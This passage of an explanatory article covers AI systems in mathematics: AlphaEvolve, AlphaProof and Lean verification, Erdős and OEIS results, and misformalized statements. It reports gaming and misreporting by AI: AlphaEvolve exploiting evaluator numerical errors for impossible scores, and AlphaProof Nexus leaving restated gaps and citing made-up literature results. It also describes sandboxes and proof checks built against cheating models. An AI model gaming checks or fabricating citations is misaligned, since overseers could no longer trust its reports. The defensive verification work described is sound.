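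| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Fewer bits in the circuit, with no percentage given | Formal requirements for verification, and approval by the chip's designers |

For the matrix program, the engineers collected the input sizes that people actually used, let the search see half of them, and kept the other half for testing. Random tests of the attention code could easily have missed a fault that appears only on rare inputs, so the experts' confirmation mattered. The circuit discovery is less impressive than it may sound, because Google's later design tools independently found the same saving.

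Novikov and colleagues published the mathematical constructions and the code for checking them, so a skeptical reader can run the check. Nobody outside Google can repeat the 0.7% measurement, so outsiders have to trust the people who measured it, though they don't have to trust AlphaEvolve.

The same applies to more recent figures. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had reduced the extra data written by Google's Spanner database by 20%, and had helped the company FM Logistic improve its routes by 10.4%. Their announcement gives little information about the tests that produced these figures, so the figures are weaker evidence than the scheduling result.

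### Sixty-seven problems in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported both failures and successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. The team thinks experts could probably have made some of the improvements with traditional methods, but AlphaEvolve let the team work on many problems at once.

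AlphaEvolve did best where a good answer needed the right combination of standard ideas. The researchers do not recommend it for problems that need deep new insights, and it sometimes struggled when the score gave no gradual path toward a solution. Because it searches for examples, it is suited to proving that something is possible, but seldom to proving that nothing better exists. The researchers had no way to use it to establish strong upper bounds on kissing numbers, for example.

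AlphaEvolve did much better with hints from experts. One problem concerns difference bases, sets of whole numbers in which every number from 1 to n is the difference of two members. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for n = 6. The aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by n, as small as possible. This ratio is 16/6, or about 2.667, for the example, and the previous record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers every difference up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat this record unaided, but it reached 2.6390 when the researchers showed it code for a classical construction.

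In another case, AlphaEvolve was looking for small Nikodym sets, collections of points that satisfy a condition about lines, but it kept finding sets larger than the best known ones. The researchers then told it what size was possible, without suggesting a method, and it eventually found several different sets of about that size.

Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when its users were experts on the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. This may be consistent with a preparation time of a few hours, if a first attempt takes hours and a good formulation takes much longer. The evaluator has to be correct as well as helpful. In one early experiment, AlphaEvolve got impossibly high scores by exploiting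 errors in a numerical calculation.

Some failures were unrelated to the evaluator. In the Kakeya needle problem, which asks how much thin triangles can overlap, AlphaEvolve beat a known construction for particular numbers of triangles. But when the researchers asked for one program that worked for any number, its first attempts were worse than the known construction when there were many triangles. It did better after they suggested that construction as a starting point.

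Several of AlphaEvolve's records were soon broken. One problem is to find how closely a function combined with itself, in an operation called convolution, can resemble a flat block. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016, and Georgiev and colleagues then got 0.961 by running AlphaEvolve for longer. Agents on EinsteinArena have since reached 0.9626.

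Bianchi and colleagues count 11 records that EinsteinArena's agents had improved by May 2026, nine of which AlphaEvolve had held. Some gains are tiny. For packing 21 circles into a rectangle, the new record differs from AlphaEvolve's in the seventh decimal place. The largest gain, from 0.921 to 0.995, was on a problem related to the prime number theorem. The platform's evaluator draws ten million samples for that problem, so the score is partly a measurement even though the problem is mathematical.

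### From a pattern to a proof: finite-field Kakeya sets

In one case, using generalizer mode, AI systems found a result, proved it and checked the proof. The problem is set in a grid like that of the cap set problem, but each coordinate runs from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime. Lines again wrap around the edges. A **Kakeya set** contains a complete line in every possible direction, and mathematicians want to know how small it can be. In the nine-point grid, where p is 3 and the dimension is 2, there are four directions and the smallest Kakeya set has seven points.

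AlphaEvolve's score was the average size of the sets that a program built, relative to the size of the grid, for many large primes. In dimension 3 it found several good constructions. One of them works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The researchers gave it to Deep Think, a Google system that reasons in ordinary mathematical language, and Deep Think derived a formula for the number of points:

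p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5 this gives 53 of the grid's 125 points. The formula matched the sizes the researchers had computed for several primes. This gave them some confidence in Deep Think's proof, but it could not rule out a mistake that affected only other primes. They then used AlphaProof to turn the proof into a formal one in Lean, which covers the infinitely many primes of this kind. The result is a small refinement, since the first two terms of the formula were already in the literature.

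AlphaProof could do this only because the argument was fairly elementary and Lean's mathematical library already contained all the facts it needed. Deep Think's proof for dimension 4 used the theory of elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate formula for the number of points, so the researchers could not compare it with the sizes they had computed. They checked this proof and the one for dimension 5 by hand, so confidence in the general result for those two dimensions depends on how carefully they read the proofs.

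## Formal proofs checked by a small program: AlphaProof and Lean

The Kakeya formula holds for infinitely many primes, so no program could have tested them all. Lean could still confirm the formula, because a proof is finite no matter how many cases it covers, and a computer can check it step by step.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

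The line first names the theorem `swap` and introduces two natural numbers, a and b, then gives the formal statement, a + b = b + a. Everything after `:=` is the **proof term**, the record of the argument that the kernel checks. Here the proof term takes `Nat.add_comm`, the theorem in Lean's library that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers n and m, and applies it to a and b.

To work out what the proof term proves, the kernel looks up the library theorem and puts a in place of n and b in place of m, which gives a + b = b + a. This matches the formal statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the last two letters were swapped, the term would prove b + a = a + b, and the kernel would reject it. A mathematician would accept either equation, but the kernel would accept the swapped version only with an extra step that turns the equation around.

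The library theorem has its own proof term, which goes back to the definition of addition. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives this definition as two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1

The kernel can use these rules to calculate that 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 are both 5, but it could go on calculating forever without covering every pair of numbers. The library proof uses induction instead. It shows that a + b = b + a when b is 0, and that if the equation holds for some b, it also holds for b + 1. It must then hold for every b. To get from b to b + 1, the proof uses these equations:

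a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1 = (b + a) + 1 = (b + 1) + a

The middle step uses the assumption that a + b = b + a. The step before it applies the second rule of addition, and the step after it applies a smaller theorem that has its own induction proof.

Most proof terms are far too long to write by hand, so people and AI systems instead write **tactics**, which are short commands such as "use induction on b" or "simplify both sides". Each tactic is a program that builds part of the proof term. Tactics can be complicated and may contain bugs, but the kernel rejects any faulty term they build, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the language model that chose them. The kernel can be much simpler than the programs around it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

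### What people still have to trust

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement. An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and one of them lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Most mathematicians accept these three, but anyone can add more. If someone adds the axiom 0 = 1, the kernel will accept a proof of any statement.

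Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof while someone works on the rest. Lean records each use of it as an axiom, so a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem shows both gaps and extra assumptions, including those in earlier results the theorem relies on.

Lean's developers recommend stricter checks when a proof might be an attempt to deceive. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. It describes four checks, from the weakest to the strongest:

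| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted the proof, given the axioms and earlier results that it uses |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps and nonstandard axioms |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that slipped in a theorem without checking it |
| comparator | Compiles the proof in isolation and compares its theorem with a separate, trusted copy of the statement |

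The isolation matters because a Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean compiles it. An attacker could use such code to tamper with the computer or with the way Lean interprets the statement. After all four checks, people still rely on Lean's logic, the code of the kernel and comparator, the isolation, and whoever wrote the trusted copy of the statement.

Checking a proof with a second kernel reduces reliance on the first one's code. Slides from Lean (2026) list the official kernel and three others, and describe a website where anyone can submit another. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug.

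Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week in July 2026. Either bug would have let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, true or false. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it did not affect comparator. The other was more serious because it worked even against comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

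An independent kernel called nanoda did not have this more serious bug. But an older version of nanoda had an unrelated bug, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official one because its programmers had carried over that part of the code, according to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. The shared flaw made lean4lean much less useful as a second check.

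Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean's check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the fault was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

Someone had to build a proof specially to exploit each of these bugs, so an honest mathematician is unlikely to hit one by accident. This is less reassuring when the proofs come from an AI system that has been under heavy pressure to get them accepted. But once a bug is found and fixed, anyone can run the old proofs through the repaired kernel and see whether they still pass.

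### How AlphaProof learned to find proofs

AlphaProof's neural network has three billion adjustable numbers, which is small for a language model today. Hubert and colleagues first trained it on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They then trained it on 300,000 examples from Lean's mathematical library, each pairing a stage of an existing proof with the tactic that came next.

AlphaProof needed many more practice problems to improve further. The researchers collected about a million problems in ordinary language, and a version of Google's Gemini model translated them into formal statements, a process called autoformalization. This produced 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia, or about 80 for each original problem.

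Many translations were probably wrong, but this matters less in training than in research, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite problem whose proof or disproof Lean can check. The problems also didn't have to come with solutions, since Lean could check any proof AlphaProof produced. In about half of its attempts, AlphaProof tried to prove that the statement was false.

The network takes the goals that remain to be proved and outputs possible tactics, along with an estimate of how promising the current state of the proof is. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or the goals that remain. Some tactics split a goal into several, and AlphaProof must then prove them all. It spends most of its time on the lines of proof rated most promising, much as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, searches through moves in chess.

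Each complete proof makes the network more likely to suggest similar steps. AlphaProof then makes more progress on harder problems, which gives it more proofs to learn from. Each time it failed on a problem, the researchers had it search a little longer on the next attempt. It seldom went back to problems it had fully proved, and never to ones it had disproved.

AlphaProof also trains while it works on the hardest problems. It generates up to millions of variants of a problem, tries to prove or disprove them, and learns from its successes before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. The table shows how often AlphaProof solved past olympiad problems with different amounts of computing per problem. A chip-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

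| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 chip-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 chip-days, with training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof was always weak at combinatorics, and even 500 chip-days did not help much.

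Some of its proofs are short. In one problem from the 2020 olympiad, a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and the four numbers add up to 1. The task is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof's proof first applies a library theorem about averages, which shows that the product of the four powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². It then uses a standard tactic for inequalities to show that this sum, multiplied by the bracket, is less than 1. Other proofs have dozens of almost unreadable lines, but the kernel checks them the same way.

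### The 2024 olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. One of them was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

Each problem is worth seven points, so the four solutions earned 28 of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. Gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won, required one more point. The comparison favors the computers, though. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each, while Google DeepMind reports that its systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

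The people who translated the problems did not supply the answers, so AlphaProof had to find them as well as prove them. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers then scored the solutions under the contest's rules.

### From contest problems to open ones

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof Nexus, which relies mainly on a general-purpose language model. The user supplies a Lean file containing the formal statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again until no `sorry` is left.

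The most elaborate version also uses AlphaProof to fill small gaps and keeps a population of unfinished proofs, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. AlphaEvolve compares programs by their scores, but Lean doesn't score unfinished proofs, so the researchers had a cheaper language model rank them and converted the rankings into ratings like those of chess players. An inaccurate rating only wasted effort, as with AlphaEvolve's search scores.

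The researchers ran this version on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Another of the nine, from 1996, concerns the sums formed by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only 0 and 1 in base 4. The problem was to determine whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets. The system proved that they don't. Its proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 are almost equal, and near those sizes the sums leave large gaps.

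Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined a sample of the failures. Often the system had left one step unproved that restated the original claim in slightly different words, and it kept doing this even when instructed not to. In other cases it left a step unproved and claimed it was a known result from the literature, but the researchers found that it had made these results up. A referee might have missed either fault in an ordinary written proof, but in Lean the unproved steps were still marked `sorry`.

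The researchers then tried a much simpler system, with only the language model and Lean, on the nine solved problems. It solved all nine, while AlphaProof alone solved none of them. The elaborate system was two to five times cheaper than the simple one on two of the hardest problems, but roughly twice as expensive on most of the others. Because the researchers tried the simple system only on problems that the elaborate one had solved, we don't know how many of the 353 the simple system would have solved.

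Solving a problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures. People still had a lot of work to do. According to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, the mathematician Gergely Bérczi chose suitable problems, validated solutions and helped write readable versions of the proofs.

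Formal proofs can also give algorithms a stronger guarantee than AlphaEvolve's measured scores. Tsoukalas and colleagues asked their system to both choose the step sizes for an optimization method and prove how fast the method converges. It found new step sizes and proved that the error after t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. This guarantee covers every problem that meets the theorem's conditions, including untested ones.

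The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where mathematicians contribute number sequences and open questions about them. Within three months, general-purpose models had done much better. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave several models a few basic tools and up to $50 for each conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 at an average cost of $10 each, about the same as for the earlier 44. In a smaller test, access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

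Because a model could run any code, Adamczewski had to assume that it might try to cheat. Each model therefore worked in an isolated environment, and only the text of its proof left that environment. A second isolated environment compiled the proof, and a third ran SafeVerify, which checked that the theorem, its definitions and its axioms were the permitted ones.

Adamczewski also ran Claude's proofs through comparator, which gave the same result as SafeVerify on nearly all of them. Comparator rejected the proofs for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, but accepted two that SafeVerify had not finished checking for lack of computing resources, which brought the total to 144.

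The figures 44 and 147 are not quite comparable, because Tsoukalas and colleagues had people confirm that the 44 formal statements were right, while Adamczewski did not review the statements again and thinks some are probably wrong. But in about two years the proposer had changed from a specialized prover to an ordinary language model, and the kernel was still enough to check its proofs.

### Navier–Stokes: a proof that people had to digest

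The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. The official problem has four versions, A to D, and proving any one is enough. In A and B the motion always stays smooth, while in C and D it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

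OpenAI announced proofs of C and D on September 8, 2026. The fluid starts at rest, and the force sets up a vortex that shrinks, stretches and accelerates until its speed becomes infinite, although its energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the argument in 88 hours. The company's GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

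According to Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result on the day it was announced. But people still had to confirm that the Lean theorem meant the same as the official problem. For example, an infinite force would easily produce infinite speeds, so it matters that the force in the theorem is smooth.

They also had to work out who deserved credit. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had announced closely related results hours earlier, and both projects built on years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A proof checker can't help with this, because a proof term contains no record of where its ideas came from.

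Understanding the proofs took longer than checking them. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof about the related Euler equations by August 22, but Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". Tao (2026) wrote on September 8 that the two had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form and Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas by phone.

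A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Much of the problem's value lay in what mathematicians would learn by solving it. The answer itself would change little for engineers and weather forecasters, who already know how well their simulations work.

On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released one for the Euler equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the new results by how "digested" they were, with the Euler proof first because people could already read it. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check, so Tao was ranking how well people understood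 them, not how likely they were to be right.

### Polynomial Hirsch: a counterexample too large to write down

Linear programming is the problem of finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply many shops from a few warehouses. The possible plans form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, usually in many dimensions. The best-known method, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner along the polyhedron's edges.

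The diameter of a polyhedron is the number of edges on the shortest path between its two most distant corners. A cube has diameter 3. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. If the conjecture is false, then no such polynomial limits the number of steps the simplex method can take, as theorists usually describe the method.

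On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the conjecture is false. Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, had not looked at the proof but wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*: "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim."

Unlike FunSearch's cap set, this counterexample is too large to check piece by piece. Huiberts passes on an AI estimate that the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, far too many for any computer to write it out. The kernel instead checks a finite argument about the polyhedron, so automatic checking can cover objects that no evaluator could run on.

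Huiberts spent the rest of the discussion on what the result means. It rules out a fast simplex method only if the method moves strictly from corner to corner, which real software does not do. Programs often shift the limits slightly before they start, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version of the simplex method that does this is fast. The new result therefore shows that shifting the limits provably helps. This interpretation is not in the Lean proof, and it took someone who knew the field to see it.

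Other experts responded similarly. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration on the problem in 2010. He heard of the solution in an email from Jesús De Loera, who was planning an online seminar to study it.

OpenAI has also published many results without Lean proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists more than a hundred groups of papers from the company's public collection and marks those that have a Lean version. Somebody still has to read the proofs without one, and OpenAI warns that some of these "could have issues".

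A Lean proof may cover only part of what the accompanying papers claim. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which is a subtler property. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that it exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers claim more, including that there are infinitely many such spaces. The theorem Lean accepted is about one space and does not establish that there are infinitely many.

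## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The theorem checked in Lean about the four-dimensional space was correct but narrower than the claims in related papers. A formal statement can also fail to express the question its author meant to ask. Lean's kernel can't detect this because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement.

Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers is a small example. These numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negatives, so Lean has to give 0 − 1 a value from that list, and the value is 0. Suppose someone writes that n − 1 < n for every natural number n, with ordinary subtraction in mind. In Lean the statement is false, because for n = 0 it becomes 0 < 0, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof that it is false.

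Division can mislead in the same way. With natural numbers, 1/2 rounds down to 0, so 1/2 × 2 is 0, but with fractions it is 1. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) points out that if someone asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 in a Lean file without naming the kind of number, a solver can answer either 0 or 1 and prove it. This is possible because the kind of number is fixed only after the answer is filled in.

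A **misformalization** is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the claim it was meant to express. The best record of them comes from Formal Conjectures, an open collection of mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind launched in May 2025. It now has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems, and is the source of AlphaProof Nexus's Erdős problems.

### False, empty, too easy, or about something else

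Some formal statements are false by accident. One problem on the mathematician Ben Green's well-known list of open problems concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. It asks whether some member of the first set and some member of the second must add up to a composite number, one that is neither 1 nor prime. The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upward. For N = 1, both sets can be {1}, so the only sum is 2, which is prime, and the answer is no. Green meant large N, as any specialist would assume.

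A misplaced bracket can change the meaning of a formal statement. Erdős problem 1054 asks whether a certain ratio f(n)/n has no upper limit as n grows. In the Lean version, this error changed the question to whether the ratio is itself infinite for infinitely many n, which is impossible for a ratio of two whole numbers.

Other statements are vacuously true, because nothing satisfies their hypotheses. One definition in the collection was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 1 + 3x + 5x², but it required an odd coefficient for every power of x. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those beyond its highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem that began "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" would then have been true whatever came next. The same thing happens whenever the hypotheses of a theorem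 contradict each other.

A missing hypothesis can make a hard problem trivial. *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Boris Alexeev's December 2025 guest post on the Lean blog Xena Project, describes his attempt to formalize a known counterexample to Erdős problem 56. Two mathematicians had found the counterexample in 1994, using a parameter equal to 212. Aristotle, a system for writing Lean proofs from the company Harmonic, instead found a trivial counterexample with parameters around 2. The published conjecture had left out a condition that readers were apparently supposed to supply. Alexeev added the condition and, after making an off-by-one error, formalized the original counterexample.

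Cases are hardest to classify when the formal statement expresses a sensible question other than the intended one. Several Erdős problems use the word "density", which means the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to a set. If that share keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, the set has an upper density of 2/3, a lower density of 1/3 and no exact density. In Problem 741, A is a set for which the sums of two members have positive density. The question is whether A can always be split into two parts that each have the same property.

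Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report what AlphaProof Nexus found for each meaning of "density". The answer is no for exact density, yes for upper density, and unknown for lower density. They also reviewed the system's nine successes, which are formal statements from seven problems, and count only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved. The system settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and a variant of problem 138, so both problems are still open.

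Sometimes researchers can ask the person who posed a problem what they meant. Tsoukalas and colleagues had AlphaProof Nexus work on another problem from Green's list, which asks whether two families of functions are the same. The system solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then told the researchers that he had meant complex-valued ones. The system could not solve that version directly, but numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, and the system proved that it worked. Erdős died in 1996, so for his problems people have to rely on what he wrote.

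### How common the errors are

*Formal Conjectures* counts 291 misformalizations that contributors have found and fixed, and sorts them by where the mistake came from:

| Source of the mistake | Number fixed |
|---|---|
| Lean's grammar, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| The way Lean represents things, such as 0 − 1 = 0 | 103 |
| A wrong translation, such as a missing hypothesis or "for some" in place of "for every" | 140 |
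| A convention that the source took for granted | 23 |
| A source that repeated an earlier one inaccurately | 15 |
| A mathematical error in the source | 1 |

In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the source was clear and correct, but the person or model writing the Lean version got it wrong. More practice and better tools should reduce these errors. Fixing the other 39 requires someone who knows the subject, because even a perfect translation of the source would have been wrong.

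These are only the errors that somebody noticed. To estimate the error rate, the project audited 100 statements drawn at random from the collection, excluding open problems. At least 14 did not faithfully express their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems and at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so a proof could earn undeserved credit.

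The three matter most to someone deciding whether to believe a result, because the four unprovable statements waste a prover's time but cannot produce a false success. The rate may well be higher for open problems, since about a third of the sample were simple tests of definitions, and unproved statements have had less scrutiny. Alexeev, who had run into many misformalizations in Erdős problems, called them "a big issue" and said they were more frequent than expected.

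### Problem 124: a correct proof of the easier version

One Friday night in late November 2025, Alexeev left Aristotle working on several open Erdős problems. By morning it had solved problem 124, which Erdős had listed as open in two collections published in 1997.

The problem starts with a few different whole numbers, all at least 3, called bases. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. We may add up powers of the bases, using each power at most once. For example, 40 = 27 + 9 + 4 uses two powers of 3 and one power of 4. Can we make every sufficiently large whole number this way?

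In the version that Aristotle solved, the powers of each base include d⁰ = 1. With the bases 3, 4 and 7 we therefore have three 1s, and the powers in order of size are

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Each number in this list is at most one more than the sum of those before it. The numbers before 16, for instance, add up to 26. This guarantees that the sums have no gaps. If the earlier powers can make every number up to S, and the next power x is at most S + 1, then including x lets us make every number up to S + x.

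It remains to show that the list always has this property, whatever the bases. Take the next power x in the list. For each base d, let dᵐ be the first power we have not used yet, so that dᵐ is at least x. The powers of d used so far add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

If we add this up over all the bases, the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1, so the total is at least x − 1. This completes the proof and shows that we can make every whole number, not just the large ones.

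Erdős had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li. That version doesn't allow the 1s. We pick any k of at least 1 and use only the powers dᵏ and above of each base d. The bases must also have no common factor, since without the 1s, bases that are all even could make only even numbers. For k = 1 and the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list of powers begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and we can't make 1, 2, 5 or 6, so the simple argument fails at the first step. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the problem's page in Formal Conjectures, gives both versions one after the other and names a solver only for the easier one.

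Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, replied that "before everyone goes crazy" someone had to check that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, then confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place. Bloom judged the question to be at the level of a mathematics competition and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously.

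Nobody knows whether Erdős meant to ask the easier question. Bloom suggested that Erdős may have had the 1996 version in mind and miscopied it. But the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Alexeev also thinks Erdős may have missed that solution, and he admires the proof's simplicity.

The Lean version also had an extra hypothesis that nobody had intended, which was harmless because Aristotle's proof never used it. So the statement had departed from the intended meaning twice, first in Erdős's wording and again in the translation, and the kernel would have accepted the proof regardless. An AI system did solve a problem that Erdős had published as open, but it would be misleading to say that the problem had resisted mathematicians for 30 years, because the version they probably worked on is still unsolved.

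### Problem 728: agreeing on the question first

Problem 728 concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It asks about numbers a, b and n for which

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

and how large the gap a + b − n can be. In particular, can it exceed any given multiple of log n?

Taken literally, this has a trivial answer. If a and b both equal n, both products are n! · n!, so the first divides the second, and the gap is n, far larger than log n. Erdős and his coauthors almost certainly didn't intend this, but the published wording didn't exclude it.

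*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that on January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had written in Lean, based on an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof resolved one reading of the problem. People on the website's forum discussed what the question should have been and agreed that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had settled on. It could, and Aristotle produced the new formal proof on January 6.

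The final theorem adds two conditions. Both a and b must lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, which rules out a = b = n, and the gap must lie between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The theorem gives infinitely many examples for any ε between 0 and 1/2 and any positive constants C₁ < C₂.

Choosing the question after seeing an answer is risky, because people could settle on whichever version the proof covers. Here, though, they rejected the first proof and asked for something harder. Tao carefully described the outcome as a solution "in the spirit of the problem" as the website's community had reconstructed it. The kernel established the theorem, but whether the theorem answers Erdős's question depends on the judgment of a few people on a forum. Their judgment seems good, and the discussion is public, so anyone who disagrees can examine their reasoning.

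Formalization can improve a question as well as distort it. Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by a high power of any prime. Contributors writing it in Lean found that it needed several more hypotheses, for example to exclude polynomials whose values are all divisible by the same high power of a prime. The website now has the corrected wording.

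### Ways of catching a wrong statement

The most direct remedy is to have an expert read the statement. A reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics checks every contribution to Formal Conjectures. This rule was already in place when the audit found its 14 unfaithful statements, so one careful reading is not enough.

Experts can also wait to check a formal statement until a system has proved it, which is much less work. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this with the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid false claims of success. But if an error makes a statement impossible to prove, experts will never check that statement and so will miss the error.

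Another method is to test the definitions. Contributors write small facts that should be true if a definition is right, and prove them in Lean. A test that 1 + 3x + 5x² has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are tests or other basic facts. For the OEIS conjectures, which Gemini had translated into Lean, Tsoukalas and colleagues made their system prove the first few terms of each sequence before it could attempt the conjecture.

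Those tests confirm that the sequence is defined correctly in Lean, at least for its first terms, but they don't check the conjecture about it. A conjecture with a missing hypothesis, or with "for every" in place of "for some", would pass all of them. The researchers therefore reviewed the proved conjectures by hand.

Automatic provers can find errors in a formal statement by trying to disprove it as well as prove it. If AlphaProof quickly refutes a conjecture that specialists believe, the Lean version is probably wrong. This method found many of the accidentally false statements, and Alexeev used Aristotle the same way. In problem 480 somebody had typed m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that depended on the typo. *Formal Conjectures* reports that people who inspect the proofs and disproofs from such runs mostly find misformalizations.

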